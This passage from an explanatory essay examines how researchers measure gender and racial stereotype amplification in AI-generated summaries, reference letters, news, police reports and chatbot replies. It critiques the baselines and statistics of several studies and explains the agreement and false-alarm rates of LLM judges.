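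A program can exaggerate patterns in the data it learned from. Suppose that 67% of the cooks in its training photographs are women, and a new photograph is too dark to reveal the cook's gender. A program designed to be right as often as possible should guess "woman". If it does so for every dark photograph, the share of women among its cooks rises above 67%. A language model that always chose the most likely next word would similarly overuse "she" after "nurse". Chatbots usually choose words with some randomness, which weakens this effect. In *Neutrality Bites*, changing the amount of randomness made little difference to the animals' genders.

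Zhao and colleagues could assume that their new photographs resembled the training ones. For generative models this assumption often fails, as Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found for the image generator Stable Diffusion. They compared its pictures of people in 62 occupations with the captioned images that trained it, using this formula:

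amplification = |% women in generated images − 50| − |% women in training images − 50|

The model at first seemed to amplify the imbalance by 12.57 points, but the captions differed from the prompts. A prompt such as "A photo of the face of a mechanic" leaves gender open, whereas captions often state it, especially when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics and only 30% of male ones. The captions that left gender open, as the prompts do, therefore described a higher proportion of men than the captions overall. Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison using captions that matched the prompts more closely.

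| What they compared | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Simple prompts with all captions naming the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Simple prompts with captions that leave gender open | 8.66 points |
| Simple prompts with the most similar captions | 6.76 points |
| Simple prompts with similar captions that leave gender open | 4.35 points |
| The captions themselves, used as prompts | 0.68 points |

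The last result is partly automatic, since a model prompted with "female mechanic" will usually draw a woman. When the researchers prompted the model only with captions that didn't specify gender, amplification was 2.05 points, so most of the original 12.57 points came from comparing unlike texts. Their method also drops any occupation that was mostly male in training and mostly female in the output, or the reverse. This keeps the formula meaningful but excludes the most extreme overcorrections, such as those Chen and colleagues found for lawyers.

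The study is about pictures, but the same problem arises with text. People write "male nurse" more readily than "female nurse", so a search for "nurse" in a model's training data would find many men whose gender is mentioned because it is unusual, along with job advertisements and obituaries. The proper comparison for a story prompt would be stories in the training data that introduce a nurse without first stating a gender. Researchers can attempt this comparison only for models whose training data is public, and most leading developers keep theirs private. A chatbot's later training also rewards some answers over others, so a gap between its stories and the original data may come from that stage.

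### Whether an accurate portrayal can reinforce a stereotype

If 90% of the nurses in a model's text are women, and so are 90% of real nurses, the model has not amplified anything relative to the population. Some people would say that there is therefore nothing wrong with its output. Guilbeault and colleagues describe a long dispute among researchers about stereotypes. Some think common stereotypes are mostly accurate, because beliefs with no basis might not have spread so widely, while others think they are mostly exaggerated or illusory. On the first view, text that matches the statistics is accurate, and changing the proportions would mislead readers. Zack and colleagues' experiment shows that such changes can be harmful, since a medical student who learned from GPT-4's "unbiased" cases would learn the wrong risks. Van der Linden and colleagues give another example, Google's image generator,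 which drew people of color as Nazi soldiers.

The opposing view is that accurate proportions can still mislead. Van der Linden and colleagues warn that matching labour statistics can "naturalize inequities", making the results of history and unequal opportunity look natural. A story seldom explains why the nurse is a woman. They also cite research in which people who did not see themselves represented in a profession were less likely to imagine a career in it. If so, accurate stories could help preserve the proportions they reflect.

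Matching workforce statistics also doesn't rule out stereotyping in the rest of the portrayal. A model could give 90% of its nurses female names, in line with the workforce, and still make all the women gentle and all the men ambitious, which no labour statistic would justify.

The defence from accuracy is strongest where readers use a text to learn frequencies, as with a set of medical cases. Even there, a teacher might include extra cases of unusual patients so that students do not overlook them. The defence is weaker for bedtime stories, because parents don't request them to learn the composition of the workforce, and a story about a male nurse isn't false. But the opposing view depends on the claim that readers absorb the proportions and take them as natural. Comparing texts with any of the four baselines can't test that claim.

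### From texts to readers' beliefs

A text amplifies a reader's belief if the belief becomes stronger than it would have been without the text. This can happen without amplification in the text itself, and vice versa. An adult who already thinks that nurses are women may not believe it any more strongly after reading an exaggerated story, while a child with no opinion may form one from an accurate set of stories.

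Readers may also not notice small differences in text. In the invented nursing example, someone who reads 20 stories, each about a different nurse, would have the following chances of encountering no male nurses.

| Source of the stories | Women among nurses | Chance of no male nurse in 20 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the workforce | 90% | 12% |
| Human fiction | 97% | 54% |
| The model | 99% | 82% |

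The move from 97% to 99% female is only two percentage points, but it raises the chance of never meeting a male nurse from about half to about four in five. Finding out whether readers would notice or care requires an experiment.

Guilbeault and colleagues randomly assigned 459 Americans to search Google Images for pictures either of occupations or of unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, the participants estimated the average age of people in an occupation. Those who had found a picture of a woman guessed 5.5 years lower than those who had found a picture of a man. But the participants chose their own pictures, so someone who already thought of an occupation as young and female might have picked a picture to match.

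A stricter comparison, against people who had searched for apples and guitars, gives a smaller effect. These people already guessed that workers in occupations they considered mostly female were about 2.2 years younger than workers in occupations they considered mostly male. Among people who had searched for pictures of the occupations, this gap was about 0.8 years wider. This is evidence that seeing stereotyped pictures can strengthen a belief, at least for a few minutes. Generated stories may not have the same effect, since a picture shows apparent age directly and a story may never mention it. These participants did not read the ChatGPT résumés, which were a separate part of the study.

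Mattavelli and colleagues' experiments tested repeated stereotypes in text, but only as bare statements such as "Women are nurturing". Evidence of how generated stories affect readers would have to come from people who read stories. *Neutrality Bites* leaves the effect on readers to future work, and Docking and colleagues call for research on whether distorted cases change doctors' decisions.

Such an experiment could randomly assign readers to one of three sets of stories: one whose characters match the proportions in the workforce, one that keeps the model's own proportions, and one about something else. The researchers would ask all the readers about nurses some weeks later. The difference between the first two groups would measure the effect of amplification. Comparing the first and third groups would show whether accurate stories also change beliefs, the question on which the dispute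 about accuracy depends.

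## News items, letters and case summaries

An evaluator can measure stereotype amplification in a summary of a medical record by comparing it with the record to see what the model added, dropped or reworded. The same method works for a reference letter written from a biography or a news item written from a press release, but not for a bedtime story, which has no source to compare against.

### One case note, two summaries

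Suppose a social worker writes this note.

> Mrs Hall, 81, lives alone. She has fallen twice since March and cannot climb the stairs. Her daughter says she "won't accept help". She turned down a morning carer because the carer came at eleven. She manages her own medication.

An evaluator makes a matched version about Mr Hall, then asks a model to summarise both.

> Mr Hall, 81, has fallen twice since March and cannot climb the stairs. He turned down a morning carer who came at eleven. He manages his own medication.

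> Mrs Hall, 81, lives alone and has some mobility problems. She manages her own medication but is anxious and won't accept help.

The evaluator splits the note into separate facts, checks what became of each one, and then looks for anything in the summaries that the note doesn't support.

| In the note | Mr Hall's summary | Mrs Hall's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Lives alone | Dropped | Kept |
| Two falls since March | Kept | Reworded as "some mobility problems" |
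| Cannot climb the stairs | Kept | Reworded as "some mobility problems" |
| Refuses help, according to the daughter | Dropped | Kept, without the daughter |
| Turned down a carer who came at eleven | Kept | Dropped |
| Manages own medication | Kept | Kept |
| Nothing about anxiety | Nothing added | Anxiety added |

A manager with one free place on a care scheme would probably give it to Mr Hall. But one pair of summaries, like one pair of stories, proves little. Over many notes, the gap between men's and women's summaries has to exceed the gap between repeated summaries of the same note. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit of treatment decisions, calls this second gap the model's "re-sampling noise floor".

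### Selection, attribution and omission

A fact-checker comparing Mrs Hall's summary with the note would see that the model had invented the anxiety, but the other differences are harder to catch.

A true detail can support a stereotype if the model selects it more often for one group. Suppose police press releases give the nationality of every burglary suspect, and a model's news items repeat it for 60 of 100 foreign suspects and 20 of 100 local ones. Every item is accurate, but readers will come away associating burglary with foreigners. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, propose a score for a similar problem, in which summaries mention people from one group more readily than people from another:

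inclusion bias = (odds of inclusion for group A / odds of inclusion for group B) − 1

The odds that a news item states the suspect's nationality are 60/40, or 1.5, for foreign suspects and 20/80, or 0.25, for local ones. The score is 1.5/0.25 − 1 = 5, where 0 would mean no bias. The calculation needs the press releases as well as the news items, because without them an evaluator couldn't tell whether the model or the police had left out the local suspects' nationality.

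A summary can easily lose attribution. In the note, the claim that Mrs Hall won't accept help is a mention, because her daughter makes it. The summary leaves out the daughter and states the claim as fact. The choice of verb can have a similar effect even if the attribution is kept. "Her daughter confirms that she won't accept help" implies that the daughter is right, and "Mrs Hall claims to be in pain" casts doubt on Mrs Hall. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* counts doubts about patients' own reports as stigmatizing language, along with labels such as "poor historian", a doctor's term for a patient who gives an unreliable account. Staff can copy such wording from note to note for years. An evaluator should record who makes each claim in the source, who makes it in the output, and which verb introduces it.

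Someone who reads only Mrs Hall's summary cannot mark the missing falls, and a program that counts its words cannot detect them. Comparing the summary with the source or a matched version reveals the omission, but somebody still has to decide which omissions matter, since every summary leaves out most of its source. Mr Hall's summary also has a serious omission, because a man who falls and lives alone may lie on the floor for hours.

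### When the source is already skewed

Steen and Markert expect a good summary to reflect its source faithfully, including any bias in it, without adding more. They accept that others might want summaries to represent all groups equally, but such summaries would have to depart from the source articles.

This choice matters because sources are seldom neutral. In the two collections of news articles that Steen and Markert examined, 62% and 74% of the gendered words were male. Articles with more male words were more often about sport, and those with more female words about family. *Neutralizing the Narrative* (2025) cites research showing that crime news often over-represents Black and Latino people. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* analysed notes from maternity admissions and found that Black patients had higher odds than white patients of having stigmatizing language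 in their records. A faithful summary of those notes would repeat the stigmatizing language, and comparing it with its source would show no amplification.

Steen and Markert used deliberately simple programs to show how a skewed source can mislead an evaluator. One program picked three sentences from each article at random. Another, sexist by design, picked the sentences with the most male words from sports articles and those with the most female words from family articles. On one of the collections, with an equal split as the baseline, the random program scored 0.15 for bias and the sexist one only 0.02, because the women in the sentences it picked from family articles balanced the overall count. With the source articles as the baseline, the scores became 0.02 and 0.10, correctly ranking the sexist program as more biased. But a third program, which ignored gender and took six sentences from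 sports articles and one from family articles, scored 0.14, so the corrected score still did not separate a preference for sport from a preference for men.

The researchers took 683 real news documents and made twenty versions of each by swapping names, pronouns and titles. They tested BART and Pegasus, two older summarising models, and three sizes of Llama 2. A person's gender made almost no difference to whether the summary included them, with inclusion bias scores between 0.00 and 0.04. The gender bias they did find was often in content the models had invented. For example, one version of BART described an executive called Melissa Levin as the company's first female executive, which the article did not support.

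### Care records with the gender swapped

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, found that the difference between genders lay in what a model left out. The study used real records of older people's needs from a London local authority. Rickman had Llama 3 correct the spelling and punctuation, then write a version of each record with the gender swapped. A program rejected any pair whose sentences did not match in number and length, leaving 617 pairs.

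Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, which gave 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries. The models were BART and T5, both from 2019, and small versions of Llama 3 and Google's Gemma from 2024. Rickman compared the summaries' sentiment, the number of words about themes such as health, and the frequency of individual words.

Gemma described men's needs more strongly, while Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure.

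| Words about | Gemma: women | Gemma: men | Llama 3: women | Llama 3: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Gemma's summaries of men had about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health than its summaries of women. Word choice differed more. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. In one pair, Gemma described the man as having "a complex medical history" and the woman as a lady living alone in a town house. In another, it said the man went to hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, and the woman had "health complications".

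Any of these differences could mean that Gemma had left out a woman's illness or invented a man's. To find out which, Rickman searched the records and summaries for 54 medical terms. Across all four models, only 18 terms appeared in a summary without being in the record, and 11 of those were in women's summaries. Invention was far too rare to explain the pattern, so most of the gap came from omission. An annotator who read only the women's summaries would have found them polite and accurate, and missed the omissions.

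Gemma's summaries were more negative about men on both of the sentiment measures Rickman used. This may not disadvantage men, because councils allocate care according to need and a bleaker description may bring more help. The two measures were also barely correlated (0.09), and Rickman discarded a third because its scores for the original records differed when only the gender changed.

The way Gemma opened its summaries may explain part of the result. It used the word "text" 5,042 times in women's summaries and 2,726 times in men's, because it more often began the women's with a phrase such as "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs". Five of the six settings limited the length, so an opening like this left less room for diagnoses. The women's summaries would still be less informative, but the cause might be these openings rather than a tendency to play down women's illnesses.

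Llama 3's clean result is harder to interpret because Llama 3 also prepared the records, and its own phrasing may have been easier for it to summarise than for Gemma. However, Rickman found the same contrast between the two models in about 400 synthetic case notes. The real records were all 200 to 500 words long, much shorter than a full case file, and Rickman excluded any that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific conditions. The study did not test whether care workers would make different decisions after reading the summaries.

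### Reference letters and what the model adds

A reference letter leaves more room for invention than a summary, because it has to praise someone and the biography it is based on may contain little praise. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) tested this with ChatGPT and Alpaca, an early open model, in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*. They took biographies from Wikipedia, made male and female versions of each, and asked the models for a letter based on each version. ChatGPT produced 6,028 usable letters and Alpaca produced 4,228.

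A classifier labelled each sentence as agentic (about leadership or achievement) or communal (about warmth or helping others). Both models wrote a higher share of agentic sentences for men. The difference for ChatGPT was highly significant (t = 10.47), but with thousands of letters even a modest gap would be. Assuming an even split between men and women, the gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation. In one pair of letters generated from the same biography, the woman was described as "great to work with" and the man as "a standout in the industry".

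Wan and colleagues then asked whether the bias was worse in content that the biography did not contain. Their test had three steps:

1. A program compared each sentence of the letter with the whole biography and decided whether the biography implied it.
2. The researchers treated every sentence that it did not imply as hallucinated, meaning invented.
3. They compared the invented sentences with the full letters, separately for men and women.

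They counted bias as amplified when a model's invented sentences were more formal, positive or agentic than its full letters for men, or less so for women. Both models amplified bias by this standard. For example, ChatGPT's invented sentences about women were significantly less agentic than its full letters about women.

The published p-values do not support that conclusion. The tests were one-sided, checking only for a rise in the men's letters and a fall in the women's. For agency in ChatGPT's letters, the men's p-value was 1.00, which in a one-sided test means a clear difference in the opposite direction. The invented sentences about men were therefore also less agentic than the full letters. In all six comparisons (three qualities in two models), the invented sentences differed from the full letters in the same direction for both genders. Tests set up this way will count any general difference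 between invented sentences and full letters as amplification for one gender.

Such a general difference is likely. "I am sure she will be a joy to work with" is a normal way to end a letter, but no biography implies it, so the program would classify it as invented. A better test would ask whether the gap between men and women is wider in the invented sentences:

amplification = (men − women in invented sentences) − (men − women in supported sentences)

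Suppose that 65% of the supported sentences about men and 60% of those about women are agentic, and that the figures for invented sentences are 50% and 40%. Invented sentences are less agentic for both genders, but the gap between men and women grows from 5 points to 10, so the model has amplified it by 5 points. Wan and colleagues' data may contain such a widening, but their tests could not show it. This does not affect their finding about the letters as a whole.

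Later studies of letters are less consistent. For *What's in a Name?*, Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024) collected 1,400 letters from ChatGPT-3.5 for the 200 most popular male and female names in the United States. Each prompt was a single sentence, such as a request for a letter recommending someone "for a research position", so ChatGPT had to invent every accomplishment. Letters for women had more communal or doubt-raising language under four of the six prompts, but achievement and agentic language was more common for men under some prompts and for women under others. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, cites the study as showing more agentic language for men and leaves out the prompts that showed the opposite, which makes the evidence look more uniform than it is.

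In *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.0 in October 2025 with thirty pairs of prompts about applicants for training in orthopaedic surgery. The two prompts in each pair described the same invented applicant, named Hannah in one and Eric in the other. Agentic words made up 2.11% of Hannah's letters and 2.15% of Eric's, and communal words made up 0.86% and 0.88%, so the classic gender difference did not appear. Hannah's letters did have significantly more auxiliary verbs, personal pronouns and words about communication. In a second round, the applicant was always called Alex and only the pronouns changed. None of those three differences recurred, but the letters with female pronouns had more "prosocial" words, such as "dependable" and "loyal".

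Mao and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's letters have systematic gender differences, but chance could explain most of them. They ran 30 tests in each of two rounds, not counting tests of explicitly gendered words. With a threshold of 0.05, about three of the 60 would be significant even if gender made no difference, and they found four. The extra communication words also amounted to less than one word per letter. However, thirty pairs are enough to detect only medium or large differences, so the study might have missed a gap as modest as the one in Wan and colleagues' letters.

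### News written from a headline

*Bias of AI-generated content* compares 8,629 news articles with versions that seven models wrote from the same headlines. A headline gives a model even less information than a biography does. *The New York Times* and Reuters published the original articles between December 2022 and April 2023. The models date from 2019 to 2023 and include GPT-2, two versions of GPT-3, ChatGPT and the first LLaMA, all long out of date.

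Every model used a smaller proportion of words associated with Black people than the journalists did, and a larger proportion associated with white people. The differences were large for Grover, a 2019 model built to write news, at 11.7 percentage points lower for Black people and 20.1 points higher for white people. For ChatGPT, they were 1.9 points lower and 2.4 points higher.

The researchers also report that, among headlines whose original article contained some female words, 57% of ChatGPT's articles had a smaller share of female words than the original. Excluding the other articles raises this percentage, even for a model whose choices vary at random, because the model could not use a smaller share of female words than an original that had none. By contrast, ChatGPT wrote about women at least as positively as the journalists did in most articles, and more negatively in 39.5%.

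In another test, ChatGPT was told to write as a journalist who believed in "Androcentrism", the view that men are superior. It refused 89% of these requests. When it complied, 64% of its articles had fewer female words than the originals, up from 57%. This result is evidence of how the model follows a biased instruction, not of whether it adds stereotypes unprompted.

The original articles serve only as a human baseline, because the models were not given them. An article about a trial may mention a Black lawyer whom the headline doesn't name, and a model may leave the lawyer out because it lacked that information. The study therefore can't distinguish stereotyping from missing information. Giving the model the reporter's notes or a press release would make it possible to compare the output with its source. Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, also compared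 generated articles with real ones, but they measured political bias, which they found consistently in models trained to follow instructions.

### Messages for a target group

Campaigns and advertisers tailor messages to particular audiences, and a model can do this from a few demographic labels. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large for short messages about energy and climate that supported either fossil fuels or clean energy, aimed at men or women in four age groups. Islam requested tailoring, so a difference between the messages is not in itself an implicit link, but the models had to choose how to address each group.

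Islam measured how forceful the messages were with an index:

persuasion index = agency + certainty + 0.1 × number of commands

Agency is the number of high-agency verbs minus low-agency verbs, divided by their total. Certainty is calculated the same way, with words such as "will" and "must" counted against hedges such as "might". GPT-4o's messages averaged 0.56 for men and 0.33 for women, and Llama 3.3's averaged 0.12 and −0.01. Mistral's difference was not significant. Certainty was the only part of the index that was significantly higher for men in all three models. Women received slightly more commands, though the difference was significant only for Mistral.

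The certainty result depends on Islam's doubtful choice to count "can" as a hedge. "Together, we can power progress", from a message to women, therefore scores as uncertain, although most readers would take it as a rallying cry. If the models used such slogans more often for women, the index would record this as hesitancy. In the printed examples, the agency score also seems to mistake the nouns "waves", "trips" and "storms" for high-agency verbs. One such mistake in a thirty-word message can move the score from 0 to 1.

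Islam also concludes that adding context, such as a US region and a theme like patriotism, amplifies the differences. But only 48 messages lacked context, compared with 1,320 that had it, and Islam considered 48 too few for tests of style or persuasion. It is therefore still unknown whether context widens the differences in how persuasive the messages are. The index also measures wording, and Islam did not test whether anyone found the messages persuasive.

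### How realistic the inputs were

These studies differ in how closely the model's task resembled real use, and in whether the task included a source against which researchers could check the output for additions and omissions.

| Study | What the model received | Source to check against |
|---|---|---|
| Rickman | Real care records, corrected and gender-swapped | Yes |
| Steen and Markert | Real news documents with swapped names | Yes |
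| Wan and colleagues, main test | Real biographies from Wikipedia, gender-swapped | Yes |
| *Bias of AI-generated content* | Real headlines | Only the headline |
| Mao and colleagues | Invented applicants and mentors | Only the prompt |
| Kaplan and colleagues | A name and the purpose of the letter | No |
| Islam | Demographic labels, sometimes a region and a theme | No |

Rickman's study is the most realistic, because councils already use models to summarise care notes. Wikipedia biographies are real documents, but few people who need a reference letter have a Wikipedia page. The artificial prompts better show what a model fills in when the prompt contains almost no information about the person, but there is less to fill in when a supervisor pastes in a CV and a page of notes.

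### Police reports and medical notes

Evidence is thinnest for police reports, where a stereotyped detail could do great harm. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, explains that tools such as Axon's Draft One turn body-camera audio into a first draft of the report. The recording is an excellent source to check the draft against. Axon (2024) says its own racial bias studies detected no significant difference between races in mistakes, omissions or incriminatory words. These are sensible things to count, but finding no difference is weak evidence of equality unless the studies were large. The counts could also miss true details selected in a stereotyped way, such as a suspect's clothes or neighbourhood.

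Outsiders can't easily check whether the officer or the AI wrote a biased phrase because, according to the digital rights group EFF, the record does not show it. Keeping the first draft alongside the recording and the final report would let an evaluator compare the draft with the recording to find the model's changes, and with the final report to find the officer's.

Models may also summarise reports that officers have already written. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) argues, without measuring the effect, that a model that does not account for bias in the officers' language could classify or summarise similar incidents differently.

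*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) measures the priority that eleven models gave to emergency calls, not how they described them. The researchers inserted one identity cue into otherwise identical transcripts. The average effect on the priority score was 0.207 in scenarios where the calls contained no clear sign of a threat, and 0.015 in the other group of scenarios. Religious appearance had more than twice the effect of race. If the same pattern holds when models write reports, evaluators should concentrate on ambiguous incidents, where the facts leave the model the most room to guess.

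AI medical scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations, raise the same questions. *Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating them, asks whether they amplify, reduce or shift the disparities already present in doctors' notes. Most published evaluations cover English-speaking patients in straightforward consultations, so they reveal little about consultations in which a daughter or an interpreter speaks for the patient and the scribe must attribute each claim to the right person.

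## Language models as judges and evidence from real chats

A model judge is a language model that labels or rates texts in place of human annotators. It can process far more text than people can, and a company can use one to study its users' requests without having its staff read them. OpenAI did this to look for bias in replies to about a million real requests. The results depend on how closely the judge's labels match those of careful readers, and researchers have tested this agreement mostly on short texts.

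### Building a judge

A judge needs a rubric, a short codebook written into the prompt. The OpenAI study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4o as the judge. It was given a user's request and two replies, and chose one of three answers: giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, doing the reverse would be, or neither. The rubric classed minor differences, such as the same content in another order, as "neither".

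A judge can also rate one text at a time. This works well for explicit stereotypes, such as a narrator who blames a theft on the thief's nationality. It works less well for the hospital stories, because the story in which Maria fetches sheets doesn't show that Daniel got to diagnose a patient in the other. A judge given both stories can compare them, but the comparison won't reveal a stereotype that both contain.

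The judge should not be told which reply went to which group. In an early version, the researchers gave GPT-4o this information, and it labelled nearly every difference as a harmful stereotype. When they swapped the groups, it often labelled the same pair as harmful again, which is a contradiction. They then hid the groups, so the judge had to infer which reply would stereotypically go to which group. They also replaced users' names in the replies with a placeholder and removed requests that gave away the user's gender or race.

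Judges also tend to favour a verdict because of its position in the list. For example, a judge might lean towards whichever verdict is listed first. Eloundou and colleagues therefore showed GPT-4o each pair twice, in both orders, and recorded the probability it gave each verdict. They kept the smaller of the two probabilities for each verdict.

| Verdict on replies X and Y | X shown first | Y shown first | Smaller value | Rescaled to add up to 1 |
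|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful if X goes to a woman and Y to a man | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Harmful if Y goes to a woman and X to a man | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| No harmful stereotype | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

With one order, a researcher would have recorded a probable stereotype. With both, "no harmful stereotype" is the likeliest verdict.

If a model's probabilities aren't available, researchers can ask the same question several times and count the answers. Repetition evens out random variation but not mistakes the judge makes every time. Researchers can find those mistakes through calibration, which compares the judge's ratings with people's ratings of the same texts. For example, GPT-4o rated one of two grammar corrections as using simpler language with 100% certainty, while people leaned towards the other. Eloundou and colleagues suggest putting worked examples in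 the rubric or training the judge on human ratings, but left both for later work.

### Answering real requests again under other names

The study is about fairness to the person using the chatbot, so the identity cue is the user's name, not a character's. In one example, a user asks for "5 simple projects for ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95% of the time when the user's name was Anthony, but only about half the time when it was Ashley. The effect depended on the prompt's wording, and the difference disappeared when "5" was changed to "some".

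ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, often through Memory, a feature that stores facts about users between conversations. The researchers took English requests that subscribers sent in late 2023 and early January 2024, and had ChatGPT answer them again with different names for the user. They used only the first message of each chat, because what a user writes next depends on the first reply.

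GPT-4o sorted the requests into 66 tasks in nine domains, such as education, employment, entertainment and travel. About a third of the requests fitted one of these tasks. The final collection had 1.1 million distinct requests, including a random sample of 100,000 that did not have to fit any task. The researchers tested six models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, three from the GPT-4 family (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini), and two that reason before answering (o1-mini and o1-preview). They used 30 common American names for the main gender comparison and 320 names to compare Asian, Black and Hispanic users with white users of the same gender.

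ChatGPT's replies vary even when the name stays the same, so some pairs will match a stereotype by chance. Eloundou and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the pairs that reverse it:

net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

Suppose Ashley gets education projects 50% of the time, Anthony gets them 5% of the time, and both get engineering projects otherwise. Ashley gets education while Anthony gets engineering in 0.50 × 0.95, or 47.5%, of pairs. The reverse happens in 0.50 × 0.05, or 2.5%. The net rate is 45%, which is also the difference between 50% and 5%. If both names got education projects half the time, 25% of pairs would fit the stereotype and 25% would reverse it, for a net rate of zero.

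### Low rates overall, higher rates in stories

On random requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest for open-ended writing, especially "write a story", where GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was over 2%. The newer models stayed below 1% on every task. OpenAI's public summary, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), notes that tasks with longer replies were more likely to produce a stereotype. Reply quality, as rated by the judge, did not differ significantly between groups.

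These rates measure differences between what users with female and male names receive, not the share of stories that contain a stereotype, which could be far higher. The rates for newer models may also understate the rates in everyday use. To compare tasks across models, the researchers supplied the name through custom instructions, a profile that users can write about themselves. In GPT-4o mini, rates were about twice as high when the name was supplied through Memory, which is on by default.

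Eloundou and colleagues also had the judge look for differences not listed in advance. It read batches of seven requests with both replies, proposed features that seemed to differ, and then checked each feature on thousands of pairs. In GPT-4o mini's stories, it chose the reply to the female name as more likely to have a female main character in 52.7% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. It chose the reply to the female name as more emotional in 52.1% of pairs, and the reply to the male name as darker in tone in 51.8%. The researchers call these results a proof of concept because the judge's assessments of such features often differed from people's.

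They also compared four of the models before and after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards good replies. On 18 tasks and a random sample of requests, the finished models produced harmful stereotypes at about a fifth of the earlier rate. Before this stage, when asked "What is 44:4", GPT-4o mini gave a user named Melissa an answer about the ratio of adults to infants, and a user named Anthony one about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Afterwards, it told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

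In that example, the training made the answer correct as well as equal. But a model that wrote the same stereotyped story for everybody would also have a net rate of zero, so some of the fall in the rate might come from replies becoming more alike.

### Agreement with human raters

To check the judge, the researchers recruited 454 people from countries where English is widely spoken. About 40 people rated each pair of replies, using nearly the same instructions as the judge. There were 52 pairs for gender and between 43 and about 50 for each racial comparison.

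| Comparison | Correlation with people | Same direction as people |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white | 0.76 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 42% |

The judge's low rates for racial stereotypes are therefore less certain than its rates for gender stereotypes. There may have been fewer racial stereotypes, or the judge may have been worse at detecting them.

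A shorter conference version, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025), gives 0.67 instead of 0.76 for the Black and white comparison. It also tests judges from other companies and concludes that none agreed substantially better with people. That is true for gender, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.85 and the largest Llama 3.1 model reached 0.82. But for the Hispanic and white comparison, the same Llama model reached 0.69, twice GPT-4o's figure. The size of this gap is uncertain because there were only 43 pairs, but the gap is still a reason to test several judges before choosing one.

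Two pairs of responses show how the judge and human raters agreed and disagreed. Asked for a joke about falling oil demand, ChatGPT compared it to the desire for a designer handbag for Kimberly and for a sports car for Robert. On a scale from −1 (certainly a reverse stereotype) to 1 (certainly a harmful stereotype), the judge gave this pair 1.00 and people gave it 0.78. Another user asked for a short biography of someone who loves books. Kimberly's version used "her" and James's used "he", but the praise was otherwise similar. The judge gave this pair 0.94 and people gave it 0.10.

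People can miss a stereotype that the judge detects. A third request asked for something bad to say when bragging. Lisa's line admitted that there was "always room for improvement", while Andrew's boasted of being exceptional. This matches a familiar stereotype of modest women and boastful men, but people's rating was 0.07, compared with the judge's 0.96. Averaging 40 opinions gives a stable measure of what people notice, but they may overlook a stereotype that is there.

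The choice of pairs limits what the 90% can show. The researchers sampled across the judge's whole range of ratings, so the sample contained many pairs that the judge had rated as clear stereotypes, which are extremely rare in ordinary chats. The sample was unlikely to include pairs that the judge had wrongly rated harmless, because far more pairs really were harmless. The researchers also favoured short requests and replies to save the raters' time, so the check provides little evidence of how well the judge rates stories, where it found the most stereotypes.

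### When almost every alarm is false

A judge can agree well with people on a balanced sample and still be wrong about nearly every text it flags when harmful texts are rare. Suppose one text in a thousand is harmful, and the judge catches 90% of harmful texts (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of harmless ones (its specificity). Among 100,000 texts, it would flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about 98% of its flags would be wrong.

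| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged texts are harmful, or about 1.8%. The judge would also report that 5.1% of texts are harmful, when the true figure is 0.1%. The general formula is

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × h) / (sensitivity × h + (1 − specificity) × (1 − h))

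where h is the share of texts that are harmful. The same judge does much better where harmful texts are more common.

| Harmful texts | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 50 | 27% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% |

If one text in a thousand is harmful, a judge would need a specificity of about 99.9% for half its flags to be right. A small validation study can't establish that, because a judge that raises no false alarms on 50 harmless texts could still have a false alarm rate as high as 6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless texts with no false alarms.

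The flags in the first table can still be useful. Two people could find 90 harmful texts by reading only the 5,085 flagged ones, which would take a twentieth of the work of reading everything. They would miss the ten harmful texts that the judge did not flag, so they should also read a random sample of the unflagged texts.

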